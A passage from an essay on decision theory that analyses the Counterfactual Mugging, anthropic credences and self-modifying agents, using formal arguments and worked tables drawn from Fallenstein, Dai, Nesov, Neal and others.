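Now suppose Ada has observation-revised utility. Like any UDT agent, she keeps her prior. Before she hears about the coin, she cares about herself in both the heads and tails outcomes, so the policy of paying is worth the usual $4,950.

Then Omega says the coin landed tails. An Ada who saw heads has not made this observation, so her money no longer counts. The heads world now contributes zero, whether she would have received $10,000 or nothing.

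- Pay: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−100) = −50
- Refuse: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0

She also refuses. Paying counts as a loss of $50 instead of $100 only because the tails world keeps its prior weight of one half. In the only world she cares about, she is choosing between losing $100 and losing nothing. A fixed world-based agent whose description covers Ada in both the heads and tails worlds would still count the $10,000, so it would pay.

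The same reversal occurs in a version of the mugging with higher stakes. Benja Fallenstein's *SUDT* (2014) sets out a simplified form of UDT and applies it to a coin with a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing heads. The coin does land heads, and Omega asks the agent to choose H or T. Omega will create a benevolent artificial intelligence if the agent picks H and destroy the world if it picks T. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have created the AI if it predicted that the agent would pick T, and destroyed the world if it predicted H. Suppose the agent values the good outcome at 1 and the bad one at 0, whichever side the coin lands on. The policy of picking H then has an expected value of 0.001, and the policy of picking T has one of 0.999. The agent therefore picks T, although this destroys the world it is in.

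A commenter called drnickbone split the outcomes by whether the agent lives in the world where they occur. For example, a good outcome in the agent's own world could be worth 1, a bad outcome there −1, and anything elsewhere 0. With the prior unchanged, H is worth 0.001 and T is worth −0.001, so the agent picks H. Fallenstein agreed that an agent with these values should pick H, because a decision theory takes an agent's values as given, but noticed that ignoring unexperienced worlds had led to the same choice as conditioning would.

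### Why the two refusals agree

In a follow-up that year, Fallenstein compared two rules, called "naive Bayesian" and "pseudo-Bayesian" decision theory. The naive rule conditions on the observation. The pseudo-Bayesian rule keeps the prior but treats the agent as indifferent to any world in which it does not make the observation. The comparison uses three quantities, defined for an observation o.

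- P(w) is the prior probability of world w.
- U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent follows policy π.
- m(w, π) is 1 if the agent makes observation o in world w when it follows π, and 0 if it does not.

The proof that they agree has four steps.

1. The prior probability of making the observation under π is D(π) = Σ{w} P(w) m(w, π). By Bayes' theorem, the probability of w after the observation is P(w) m(w, π) / D(π).
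2. The naive rule averages U with these new probabilities. It therefore maximises N(π) / D(π), where N(π) = Σ{w} P(w) m(w, π) U(w, π).
3. The pseudo-Bayesian rule replaces U(w, π) with m(w, π) U(w, π), which is zero in every world without the observation. Averaged by the prior, this is Σ{w} P(w) m(w, π) U(w, π), which is N(π) again.
4. Suppose D(π) is the same positive number for every policy. Dividing by a positive constant never changes which of two numbers is larger, so N and N/D rank the policies in the same order.

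In the mugging, only the coin determines whether Ada sees tails, so D is 0.5 whatever her policy.

| Ada's policy | N | D | N/D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 0 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 1 × (−100) = −50 | 0.5 | −100 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × 0 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The perception-based agent compares the figures in the last column, and the observation-revised agent compares those under N. (If several people in one world had made the observation, Dai's observation-revised function would add up their money, and U would have to do the same.) Nobody could tell from Ada's refusal alone whether she had ruled out heads or stopped caring about it.

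A contributor to the discussion of *EDT with updating double counts* similarly argues that evidential decision theory works without updating, and that excluding worlds where you don't exist is a kind of updating that doesn't change behaviour in normal situations.

Treating the refusal as a matter of concern does add one possibility, because concern comes in degrees. Dai has considered an agent that cares less about the worlds it has ruled out without becoming wholly indifferent to them. If Ada multiplies the value of money in the heads world by k, she pays when

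0.5 × k × 10,000 > 0.5 × 100,

which means when k is above 0.01. If the prize were $101, k would have to exceed about 0.99. At Nesov's stakes, then, the observation-revised agent refuses only because its concern for the Ada who saw heads drops almost all the way to zero.

### A utility for not existing

The proof works only if D is the same for every policy. D varies when the agent's choice affects whether it makes the observation, and the pseudo-Bayesian rule then depends on a number that conditioning never uses.

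Normally we can add a constant c to every utility without changing any decision. This holds for the naive rule, because every policy's score changes from N/D to N/D + c. The pseudo-Bayesian score changes from N to N + cD, so if D differs between two policies, a large enough c can reverse their order.

In Fallenstein's example, Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a certain button. If the agent's life would be worth 5, pressing scores 5. Not pressing scores 0, because no world would then contain the agent, so the agent presses. Subtracting 10 from every utility makes the same life worth −5, but the rule still assigns 0 to worlds without the agent, so the agent doesn't press. Settling the matter requires deciding how good a life must be to be better than no life.

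The naive rule fails differently here, because N and D are both zero for the policy of not pressing, and 0/0 is undefined. Abram Demski's essay *Coherent Care* discusses a more familiar case of this problem, a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An agent that would leave the small box even if it saw that the large one was empty will find the large one full. Its policy therefore gives seeing an empty box a probability of zero, so probabilities conditional on seeing one are undefined.

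Fallenstein thought this left the pseudo-Bayesian rule with two possible justifications, both unattractive. If the rule is only a device for imitating updating, it is odd that a utility for not existing affects decisions, since ordinary updating has no such quantity. Alternatively, the agent might really be indifferent to worlds without the observation. Its choices would then be right by its own values, but Fallenstein considered those values wacky, since the agent would not care even about a version of itself that was identical until five seconds ago.

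Dai's observation-revised agent has values of this second kind, so the puzzle about the extra number barely applies to it. Its utility is a sum of people's money, so the total is zero if nobody has made the observation. The complaint that its values are strange still applies. Ada valued the winner's $10,000 before the toss, but what she sees a moment later makes her stop valuing it.

### Fallenstein's button

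Another case is worse for both rules, because D is constant and they agree on an answer that looks plainly wrong. Omega wakes you in 2100, after decades in suspension, and hands you a box with a button. It explains that either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press the button, or humanity has wiped itself out and Omega predicted that you would not. In any other circumstances, Omega would still have woken you, but without giving you the button. Fallenstein attached a terrible penalty to pressing, but a loss of $1 is enough to make the point.

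You would like humanity to have flourished, but its fate was decided long before you woke, so pressing the button can only cost you a dollar.

To work out what the rules recommend, suppose that each fate had a prior probability of one half, that Omega's predictions are right 99% of the time, and that you value humanity's survival at $1,000,000. (Any sum much larger than a dollar would do.)

| World | Prior probability | You get the button if you would press | You get the button if you would not press |
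|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity flourished, Omega predicts correctly | 0.495 | Yes | No |
| Humanity flourished, Omega predicts wrongly | 0.005 | No | Yes |
| Humanity died out, Omega predicts correctly | 0.495 | No | Yes |
| Humanity died out, Omega predicts wrongly | 0.005 | Yes | No |

If you would press, the worlds with the button have a total probability of 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5. If you would not, the button appears in different worlds, but their total probability is still 0.5. D is therefore the same for both policies, so the two rules must agree.

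| Your policy | Pseudo-Bayesian score (N) | Naive score (N/D) | Updateless score, counting every world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | $494,999.50 | $989,999 | $499,999.50 |
| Don't press | $5,000 | $10,000 | $500,000 |

Under both rules, you press. By the naive rule, pressing is excellent evidence that humanity flourished, since Omega would probably not have given the button to a presser otherwise. By the pseudo-Bayesian rule, you care only about worlds where somebody holds the button, and your choice changes which worlds those are, though not what happened to humanity in them. In both cases you lose a dollar without changing humanity's fate. Under the updateless rule, you count all four worlds, find that humanity's chances are the same under either policy, and keep the dollar. This saves 50 cents on average, because a presser has an even chance of getting the button and losing $1.

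We can make the case selfish by replacing humanity's survival with an inheritance. Suppose that while Ada was in suspension, a relative left her either $1,000,000 or nothing, and Omega's offer depends on which, with the same numbers as before. Both designs refuse the mugger, but here an Ada with observation-revised utility presses the button and the two-environment version of AIXI doesn't. The money is in her account in one of AIXI's environments and not in the other, and pressing costs $1 in both without affecting whether it is there. Under Fallenstein's naive rule, pressing can count as evidence about the inheritance because m depends on the policy, but in Hutter's formula, whether an environment fits the history depends only on actions the agent has already taken.

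Fallenstein considered a patch under which the agent rules out a world only if no available policy would lead to the observation there. With the button, each of the four worlds contains the observation under one policy or the other, so the agent rules out none of them and keeps its dollar. Fallenstein found the patch ad hoc, partly because its result could depend on which actions we list as possible, and concluded that agents should give up updating in general and choose policies by the prior. But the patched agent would still refuse to pay the Counterfactual Mugger, since no policy would lead Ada to see tails in a world where the coin landed heads. An agent can therefore avoid the mistake with the button and still refuse Omega, so the button case counts against the naive and pseudo-Bayesian rules but doesn't show that refusing Omega is a mistake.

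## Whether the chance of being a simulation gives a selfish agent a reason to pay

Both refusals depended on Ada knowing that the coin landed tails once Omega says it did. She may not know this if, after heads, Omega predicts her answer by telling a copy of her that the coin landed tails and asking it for $100. The copy hears what the real Ada would hear after tails, so when Ada hears the request, she cannot tell whether she is the copy. If she is, agreeing to pay causes Omega to give the real Ada $10,000, and refusing causes it to give her nothing.

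The argument began with Newcomb's problem. The statistician Radford Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) points out that a simulation good enough to predict a difficult choice would be conscious, at least if anything that works like a mind is a mind. The person choosing therefore cannot know that he is not the simulation. Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) reaches the same conclusion by considering what the predictor must know. You could base your choice on anything, such as whether an obscure childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. To predict you reliably, a predictor must therefore know so much about you that it contains a copy of you, and your choice can then affect the prediction through ordinary causation.

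Suppose Omega runs one copy after heads and none after tails. Exactly one Ada then hears the request whichever way the coin lands, so it seems reasonable for her to give each possibility a credence (a degree of belief) of one half. Compared with refusing, paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950.

This equals the value paying had before the toss, but Ada has not used the updateless rule. She counts the $10,000 because the coin may really have landed heads, and she counts only what her answer would cause.

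The argument relaxes Nesov's condition that Omega is honest, since Omega tells the copy that the coin landed tails when it landed heads. If Omega were also honest with its copies, hearing "tails" would prove to Ada that she was not one of them, and the argument would give her no reason to pay.

### What the copy gains

The $10,000 goes to the real Ada, and Omega presumably switches the copy off soon after it answers. Whether the copy has a reason to pay therefore depends on its utility function.

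| Ada's utility function | Value of paying if she is the copy | Value of paying if she is real | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-based | 0 | −100 | −50 |
| Observation-revised | 0 | −100 | −50 |
| Fixed world-based, with a description of the real Ada | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |

Agents with either of Dai's selfish designs still refuse to pay. With perception-based utility, paying gains the copy nothing, because it never sees the prize arrive. If the copy also minds losing its simulated $100, paying is worth −100 whether the agent is the copy or the real Ada after tails. Observation-revised utility covers everybody who has made the same observation, which includes both the copy and the real Ada after tails, since both have heard the request. But the prize goes to the real Ada after heads, who has not heard it, so her money doesn't count.

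Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, accepts the corresponding point about Newcomb's problem, that a simulated person who cares nothing for the real one should choose as if he were real, and causal decision theory then tells him to take both boxes. But Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since the two people think nearly identical thoughts and neither can rule out being the other. He even doubts that it is coherent, because who a person is changes from minute to minute. Someone who cared nothing for people who closely resemble him would therefore care nothing for his future self either, and an egoist needs a future self to act for.

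This is a good argument against an egoist who picks out his future self by resemblance, but Dai's agents don't identify their future selves that way. A perception-based agent adds up the rewards in a single stream of observations. The real Ada's rewards are not in her simulated copy's stream, however alike the two are, so Omega would have to reward the copy itself to give it a reason to pay.

Concern for the original can also be partial. If Ada's credence that she is the copy is c, and as a copy she would value the real Ada's money at a fraction s of her own, she pays when

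c × s × 10,000 > (1 − c) × 100.

If c is one half, s must exceed 0.01. An observation-revised agent needed the same amount of concern for the Ada who saw heads.

### How many copies there are

From here on, suppose that Ada cares about the real Ada's money even if she is a copy. Her answer may still depend on c, and there are two main rules for setting c. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) uses cases of this kind to separate different meanings of "selfish". It also defines the two rules, roughly as follows.

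- **Self-sampling assumption:** give each possible world its ordinary probability, then treat yourself as a random pick from the observers in that world who belong to your reference class, the group you might have been in.
- **Self-indication assumption:** treat yourself as a random pick from all the observers you might be, in all possible worlds.

The standard test case is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters wake her once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. Under self-sampling, the probability of heads when she wakes is 1/2. Under self-indication, it is 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads.

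Suppose Omega runs n copies after heads, picks one at random and acts on that copy's answer. If the reference class contains only those whom Omega asks for money, self-sampling still gives Ada a credence of 1/2 that she is a copy. Self-indication gives n/(n + 1). Under either rule, the chance that Omega acts on a given copy's answer is 1/n, so a causal agent values a copy's agreement to pay at 10,000/n.

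| Copies after heads | Value of paying, self-sampling | Value of paying, self-indication | Value of a policy of paying, before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,950 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| 10 | $450 | $900 | $4,950 |
| 200 | −$25 | $49 | $4,950 |

With 200 copies, a causal agent that uses self-sampling refuses a deal it would have accepted before the coin toss. With self-indication, the expected value of paying is 9,900/(n + 1), where n is the number of copies. This shrinks as n grows but stays positive.

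An evidential agent needs self-sampling instead. It treats its own payment as evidence that all the copies pay, so with self-sampling it values paying at $4,950 however many copies there are. With self-indication it counts the prize too many times. If there were 200 copies and the prize were only $1, it would value paying at (200 × 1 − 100)/201, or about 50 cents, although the policy loses $49.50 on average. Armstrong notes that evidential reasoning with self-sampling generally leads to the same decisions as causal reasoning with self-indication, so nobody can infer an agent's credences from its choices alone.

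A further difficulty with self-sampling is that Ada's credence that she is a copy depends on who else is in the reference class. After heads the real Ada also exists, though Omega asks her for nothing. If she belongs to the reference class and there is a single copy, only one of the two observers in the heads world hears the request, and Ada's credence that she is that copy falls to 1/3. If we add a million bystanders to each world, it returns to almost exactly 1/2. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, by Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, describes the same sensitivity to outsiders in Sleeping Beauty.

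Dogramaci and colleagues also examine rules that give massively deceived observers less probability than others. These rules are meant to avoid scepticism. If the universe contains many simulated minds with your evidence, giving each of you the same probability makes it likely that you are a simulation. If Ada gives the copy a tenth of the weight of a real person, her credence under self-indication that she is the copy is 1/11, and paying is still worth about $818. She refuses only if she gives it less than a hundredth of the weight. It is unclear whether any discount should apply, since a copy that suspects it is a copy is hardly massively deceived, and they leave "massively deceived" largely undefined.

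### Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorems

In the cases so far, causal decision theory with self-indication recommends the policy that is best before the toss. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigate how generally this holds in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

Their decision problems pass through a series of states. In each state a "dependant" picks an action, which determines the next state, possibly with some chance involved. A dependant can be the agent, a copy, a prediction or anything else whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. A dependence function takes the probabilities with which the agent would choose each action and returns the dependant's probabilities. For an exact copy, these are the same. A single utility function assigns values to the final states, whichever dependant the agent turns out to be.

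The agent chooses causally, so its choice at one decision point may depend on what it expects to do at the others. A policy is ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it at every other decision point has no reason to deviate from it at this one.

A variant of the mugging shows why this matters. Omega runs three copies after heads and goes by the majority, as a predictor does in one of Neal's versions of Newcomb's problem. Let x be the probability that Ada pays when asked, and suppose that each copy randomises separately. By self-indication, her credence that she is a copy is 3/4. Her answer then matters only if the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2x(1 − x). Paying is therefore worth

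3/4 × 2x(1 − x) × 10,000 − 1/4 × 100

more than refusing. If x is 1, the first term is zero: Ada expects the other copies to pay anyway, so she would rather keep her $100. Always paying is therefore not ratifiable. The expression is zero when x is about 0.9983, and this is also the best policy before the toss, worth four cents more than always paying.

But never paying is also ratifiable, because one copy cannot form a majority alone. Paying with probability 0.0017 is ratifiable too, although it is the worst policy, with an expected loss of four cents. A causal agent can justify the best policy once it expects to follow it, but its reasoning doesn't lead it to choose that policy over the other two.

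Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that when all the dependants are exact copies, every policy that is best in advance is ratifiable under self-indication. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) gives a similar result for updateless policies and notes that ratifiability is necessary but not sufficient for a policy to be the best. Cooper and colleagues extend the positive result to dependants that are not exact copies.

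- **Dependants that act like simulators.** Some dependants behave as if they sampled the agent's action a fixed number of times and responded to the results. The agent can then divide its credence as though each sample were a copy of itself, and the best policy is ratifiable.
- **Differentiable dependence.** If the dependence function has a well-defined slope everywhere, the best policy is ratifiable even without a simulation model of the whole problem. The agent's credences give more weight to dependants that respond more strongly to small changes in its policy.
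- **Continuous dependence.** If the function merely has no jumps, simulation models can approximate it as closely as we like. Some sequence of policies that are ratifiable in these models approaches the set of best policies.

For simulator-like and differentiable dependants, a policy is ratifiable exactly when the slope of expected utility, calculated in advance, is zero or negative towards each action. In the three-copy game, never paying passes this test because the slope towards paying is negative. Paying with probability 0.0017 also passes because it is a minimum of expected utility, and the slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

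The results can fail if a dependence function is discontinuous, as it is when Omega rewards only agents certain to pay and gives nothing to one that pays 99.99% of the time. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem with a discontinuous function and a single best policy that no reasonable theory of self-location makes ratifiable. A reasonable theory here gives some credence to being any exact copy that has a chance of existing, lets the agent believe that its action makes that copy more likely to act the same way, and gives no credence to situations that have no chance of arising. Dropping the last requirement helps little. For any theory that meets the other requirements, there are problems, with dependants as close to exact copies as we like, in which every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability is ratifiable, though some of these policies are better than others.

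The theorems also require copies to randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes, and a predictor runs a copy of the agent and puts $3 in the box the copy doesn't buy. If the copy buys nothing, the predictor picks a box at random. If the agent and its copy randomise independently, the best policy is to toss a coin to choose which box to buy, which makes an average profit of 50 cents. If they always make the same random choice, a buyer gets the empty box, so the best policy is to buy nothing. A causal agent still wants to buy, because whatever it expects the copy to do, the box the copy is less likely to buy has at least an even chance of containing $3.

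None of this applies to Dai's selfish designs. The theorems use one utility function for every dependant, but a perception-based Ada values the $10,000 only if she is the one who will see it.

### Predictors that do not simulate

*Counterfactual Mugging* says only that Omega "can compute the counterfactual truth", although an early commenter imagined it simulating the request. Omega might instead rely on statistics about people like Ada. Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction of people requires simulating their thoughts, but that a predictor could do well enough for Newcomb's problem by sorting people into categories. In that case the chooser could not be a simulated copy, and Neal recommends taking both boxes. The Counterfactual Mugger needs an accuracy of only just over 50.5%, so categories might be enough there too. A causal agent that knew Omega predicted this way would refuse to pay.

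Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with a prediction even if it involves no simulation, because they think what matters is whether the prediction behaves as the agent does. They model a predictor that is right 75% of the time as one that runs a copy half the time and otherwise guesses at random. In the same way, we can treat an Omega with accuracy r as one that runs a copy with probability 2r − 1. If r is 0.6, then after heads it runs a copy one time in five. Self-indication then gives Ada a credence of 1/6 that she is the copy, and paying is worth about $1,583. More generally, she pays exactly when paying is the better policy before the toss.

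The arithmetic works, but with a statistical Omega it requires Ada to have a credence of 1/6 that she is an entry in a table. She has experiences and the entry presumably has none, so she has excellent evidence that she is not the entry. If she has perception-based utility, she would have no reason to pay even with that credence, because the entry receives no rewards.

The chance that somebody is simulating Ada is also not enough to give her a reason to pay. Suppose Omega predicts using statistics, and after heads a hobbyist unconnected to Omega runs a copy of Ada and asks it for $100. Ada may well be that copy, but the copy's answer has no effect on anyone's money, so for a causal agent paying has an expected value of −$50 even if she cares about the real Ada. An updateless agent with the same concern for the real Ada pays whether or not anyone runs a copy, provided that Omega's prediction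 depends closely enough on the agent's policy.

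## What an agent that refuses would turn itself into

An agent that would refuse Omega may not want to stay that way. If Ada can edit her own program and expects to meet Omega, she can turn herself into an agent that pays. Dai objects that both perception-based and observation-revised utility would lead her to do this, and so fail the test of reflective consistency.

### The test

*Timeless Decision Theory* calls a decision procedure reflectively inconsistent if an agent that uses it wishes it had a different one. Let A be Ada's present procedure, and let V(B) be the expected utility of running procedure B from now on. She calculates V by A's own rule, with her present beliefs and her present utility function. A is then reflectively consistent when

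V(A) ≥ V(B) for every procedure B that she could install.

An agent that cannot edit itself can still fail the test, because it can wish before the toss that it were a payer.

Dynamic consistency is a narrower property. A dynamically consistent agent makes the choice it planned to make. Yudkowsky uses a game to show how an agent without this property can lose money. At noon somebody rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends if the die shows more than 34. Otherwise, a switch determines the prize at 12:05. In position Y the player gets $2,400 for certain, and in position X the player has a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500 and otherwise gets nothing. Before noon many people prefer X, because they will probably win nothing either way and $2,500 is more. If the game continues after the first roll, the same people prefer the certain $2,400. If they will pay a penny to act on each preference, they pay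 once to move the switch from Y to X and again to move it back.

Every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, since it wishes its later self would choose differently. abramdemski and JoshuaFox classify causal and evidential agents that refuse the mugger as dynamically inconsistent, because both would have agreed beforehand to pay. A causal theorist can object that the agent's preferences never reversed, because deciding early affects what Omega predicts and deciding late does not. Yudkowsky discusses the same defence for Newcomb's problem. Even if the defence succeeds, the agent is still reflectively inconsistent, because it expects to do better with another decision procedure.

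An agent has stable goals if it doesn't want to change its utility function, even if it wants to change its rule for choosing. A perception-based Ada can replace that rule and still value each dollar she sees as before, so her goals are stable although her procedure was not. An observation-revised Ada already uses the updateless rule. She refuses only because her utility function changes when she hears "tails", so she would want to prevent that change.

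### Consistent on which problems?

No agent that chooses by consequences can pass the test on every problem. In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence offers a parent two boxes, containing $1,000 and $2,000, and monitors the parent's thoughts. It will kill the parent's three-year-old daughter unless the parent picks the box that comes first in alphabetical order solely because it comes first, and not to save her. A parent who could modify their own program would add an exception, "between 7AM and 8AM on July 3rd, 2109", and choose alphabetically during that hour. Yudkowsky doesn't think this reflects badly on the parent's old procedure. A procedure is therefore reflectively consistent only relative to the problems the agent expects.

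*Timeless Decision Theory* classifies problems by what their outcomes may depend on. In an action-determined problem, the outcome depends only on what the agent actually does, so a causal agent has no reason to rewrite itself. In a decision-determined problem, such as Newcomb's problem, the outcome may depend on what kind of choice the agent makes at a decision it faces at some point, so a predictor can act before the agent does. Yudkowsky describes an agent, Gloria, who works out which kind of choice leads to the best outcome and makes that choice. Gloria is therefore reflectively consistent on all decision-determined problems.

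On a strict reading, the Counterfactual Mugger falls outside both classes, because if the coin lands heads, Omega acts on a decision that Ada never faces. To include it, we need a wider class in which outcomes may depend on the agent's whole policy.

An agent can also pass the test for poor reasons. A causal agent might be so proud of its way of thinking that no sum of money could persuade it to change. Yudkowsky calls such an agent reflectively consistent, "but only trivially so". He also jokes that an agent which always takes the alphabetically first option is consistent, since no decision theory comes before "alphabetical". A refuser can also pass simply because of what it expects. If Ada thinks No-mega, who rewards refusers, will come out of Caspian's magic box more than about 33% of the time, she has no reason to become a payer.

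### Becoming a payer in advance

Suppose Ada thinks she will meet the mugger tomorrow with probability q, and that rewriting herself today costs c dollars. Omega will examine her overnight and toss the coin in the morning. If she stays a refuser, she gains nothing from the meeting. If she becomes a payer, Omega will foresee that she pays, and the change is worth

q × 4,950 − c.

If she is certain to meet the mugger and changing herself is free, the change gains her $4,950 in expectation. If the chance of meeting the mugger is one in a thousand, the expected gain is $4.95, so a change that costs $5 isn't worth making.

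Ada accepts this argument today under either of Dai's selfish designs. With perception-based utility, she still thinks the coin may land heads, in which case she would see the $10,000 arrive. (Her hypotheses must allow the prize to depend on what she would do after tails, and AIXI's hypotheses don't allow this.) With observation-revised utility, she still cares about herself in both outcomes because she has not yet heard about the coin.

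Ada's rewrite must stay in place after she learns that the coin landed tails. If she could restore her old program at that point, doing so would be the right choice by her old reasoning, and Omega would foresee that too. She therefore needs either a lock that prevents her from changing back or a successor that doesn't want to change back.

Nesov stipulated that you hadn't heard of the game before the coin fell, so you couldn't have prepared for this particular offer. Ada could still have prepared for offers of the same general kind. If she once thought such an offer had a one-in-a-million chance of coming, rewriting herself to handle offers of that kind was worth about half a cent to her, and she should have done it if it cost less.

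### When Omega looked

An agent that reasons causally does not turn into Gloria. A problem from Soares and Fallenstein shows why the timing of a change to an agent matters. An agent will play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose we can edit one of the players after the copying. If the other cooperates with probability p, our player gets 2p on average by cooperating and 2p + 1 by defecting, so if we reason causally, we should make it defect. If we write the program before the copying, both players will run it. Each then gets 2 if we write a cooperator and 1 if we write a defector, so we should write a cooperator.

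*Son of CDT*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, applies this to the successor of an agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT). In Newcomb's problem, the successor leaves the small box if Omega examined the successor itself, but takes both boxes if Omega examined its maker and deduced what the successor would do. To apply the same reasoning to the mugger, we can suppose that Ada rewrites herself at seven o'clock.

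| When Omega examined Ada | Value to her, at seven, of making the successor pay | What the successor does after tails | Average gain if Omega predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| After seven | +$4,950 | Pays | $4,950 |
| Before seven | −$50 | Refuses | $0 |

The second row assumes that the toss is still to come. In an online discussion of the Newcomb version, one participant doubted that a causal agent would write such an exception for earlier predictions. They argued that an omniscient Omega would already have known at 6:59 that the agent was about to change, so the agent had no motive to make the exception. Another participant replied that an agent that reasoned this way would not have been a causal agent to begin with. Nothing a causal agent does at seven can cause an event at 6:59, so it treats the earlier prediction as fixed and adds the exception to get a little more money.

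I think the reply is right about an agent that applies causal reasoning to every detail of its successor's program. For Ada, the exception saves $100 with probability one half. If Omega foresaw the exception at 6:59, she also loses the $10,000 with probability one half, but she doesn't count that as an effect of her edit. (This assumes she is sure that she is the original. If Omega predicts by running a copy of her from 6:59 onwards, the Ada who makes the edit at seven might be that copy, and her edit would then affect the prediction.)

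The boundary depends on causation, not on the time. Suppose two Omegas make their predictions at eight o'clock. One reads Ada's new program. The other has only a snapshot of her old program from 6:59, from which it deduces the rewrite and its consequences. They reach the same prediction, but the successor pays the first Omega and refuses the second, because the rewrite affected only what the first one read. According to Arbital, if the successor builds further agents, they all inherit the same boundary.

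This boundary can be expensive. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who can release a computer virus that will cost a wealthy agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if sure that the agent will pay. A causal agent pays once the virus is out, since that saves $50 million, so the researcher releases it. If the agent rewrites itself before the researcher obtains its program, it can become an agent that never pays, and the researcher doesn't release the virus. If the researcher already has the old program and predicts from that, the agent believes that rewriting itself can't affect whether the virus is released. It therefore builds a successor that pays, and the researcher, foreseeing this, releases the virus.

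An evidential agent, by contrast, agrees to pay at any time before it learns how the coin fell. If it rewrites itself before learning the result, its successor pays even if Omega examined the original agent long before the rewrite.

### Sons of X

The researcher Scott Garrabrant uses "Son of X" for whatever an agent of type X would turn itself into, and finds such agents unsatisfying to study. He considers them opaque, because we must first work out what X would build and then what that would do. He also sees no independent reason to favor them, since anyone who had one would probably have given Son of X its own name. Someone replied by asking why this should matter in practice, arguing that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway.

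Garrabrant also argued that updatelessness and having a successor are the same thing for an agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself. While its resources are small, the agent chooses the program it will run once they are larger. The later agent is the earlier one's successor, and it is also updateless about the results of the longer calculations, because it follows a policy that the earlier agent chose before knowing them.

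Nesov objected that self-modification preserves too little. An agent that plans for future observations can change itself so that its values survive them, but the values it saves "ignore counterfactuals that are not in the future" of the change. Suppose Omega tossed a coin yesterday, Ada learned last night that it landed tails, and Omega will toss another coin tomorrow. If Ada rewrites herself today, her successor will consider the heads outcome of tomorrow's toss but not of yesterday's. It will therefore pay if tomorrow's coin lands tails but refuse to pay for yesterday's toss, even if the two offers are otherwise identical. Nesov concluded that an agent's values should cover outcomes like yesterday's heads from the start.

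### The blue sky

Benja Fallenstein gave an extreme example of this limit. Omega tells you that it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed heads. The coin landed tails, so the sky is blue, and Omega asks you for $100. Everyone has seen a blue sky all their lives, so nobody was ever in a position to expect $4,950 from becoming a payer. In an April 2010 post, *Self-modification is the correct justification for updateless decision theory*, Fallenstein accepted that you should refuse, because the only reason to pay the mugger is that you would have wanted to become a payer, and in this case you never would have.

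Fallenstein's argument works only if everybody has known Omega's rule all along, as well as the colour of the sky. As one commenter later observed, you may know that the sky is blue without knowing what that implies. Until Omega explains the rule, you might think it equally likely that Omega asks for money under a blue sky and rewards payers under a green one, or the reverse. In that state, a general rewrite is worth the usual $4,950 if you are sure to meet Omega.

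In 2014 Fallenstein decided that you should pay after all. The new argument uses what Fallenstein called an l-zombie (short for "logical zombie"), a person who could have existed but doesn't. We can think of an l-zombie as a program that would compute that person's thoughts if anyone ran it, though nobody ever does.

1. If the coin had landed heads, the sky would be green, and the person you are now would be an l-zombie.
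2. Omega could still predict what that person would do when asked for $100, without running a simulation, and would act on the prediction.
3. The l-zombie's reasoning would be the same as yours: "I have experiences, so I exist, so the sky is blue and the coin landed tails."
4. There is no way to let only the people who really exist reason like this. If the reasoning leads to refusal, it costs the green-sky world its prize.

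Fallenstein thought that reasoning from one's own existence was usually harmless, since everyone who actually has the thought "I exist" is right. It causes trouble only when something in the real world depends on what a nonexistent person would have decided. The button case was another reason for the change of mind.

Some readers objected that finding out what an l-zombie program would say in effect requires running it, and that once run it is no longer an l-zombie. Others replied that someone who has seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can guess what it does to 10,000 without running it. Omega need not be infallible, so a guess of that kind is enough.

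It is harder to explain why Ada should care about the prize in the green world. Her own expectations once favoured paying in the ordinary mugging, but they never did in the blue-sky case. The argument must therefore rely on a prior that leaves the colour of the sky open, which nobody has ever held as a state of belief. Fallenstein's main examples also put the future of humanity at stake, and an unselfish agent might care about that in either world. But Ada is selfish, and the green-sky winner grew up under a different sky and shares none of her observations of the sky. If Ada has perception-based utility, that person's $10,000 never enters her own stream of perceptions. If she has observation-revised utility, she stopped caring about green-sky people when she first looked up. The 2014 argument therefore gives neither of Dai's selfish agents a reason to pay by its present values, and the argument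 from self-modification doesn't apply to them either.

Fallenstein thought an agent could pay and still believe that the coin landed tails. The 2010 post was partly a reply to Dai's *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (2010), which concerns whatever stops life from spreading through space. Dai imagined a choice between letting Omega destroy the world now and having Omega destroy it a million years ago. Destroying it now is better, because humanity will at least have existed until now. Dai inferred that we should be glad to learn that the obstacle lies ahead of us. By 2014 Fallenstein agreed with the choice but no longer thought it meant we should be glad. On this view, an agent may choose as if it had not updated and still believe and feel what its evidence warrants.

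### Which agents keep their goals

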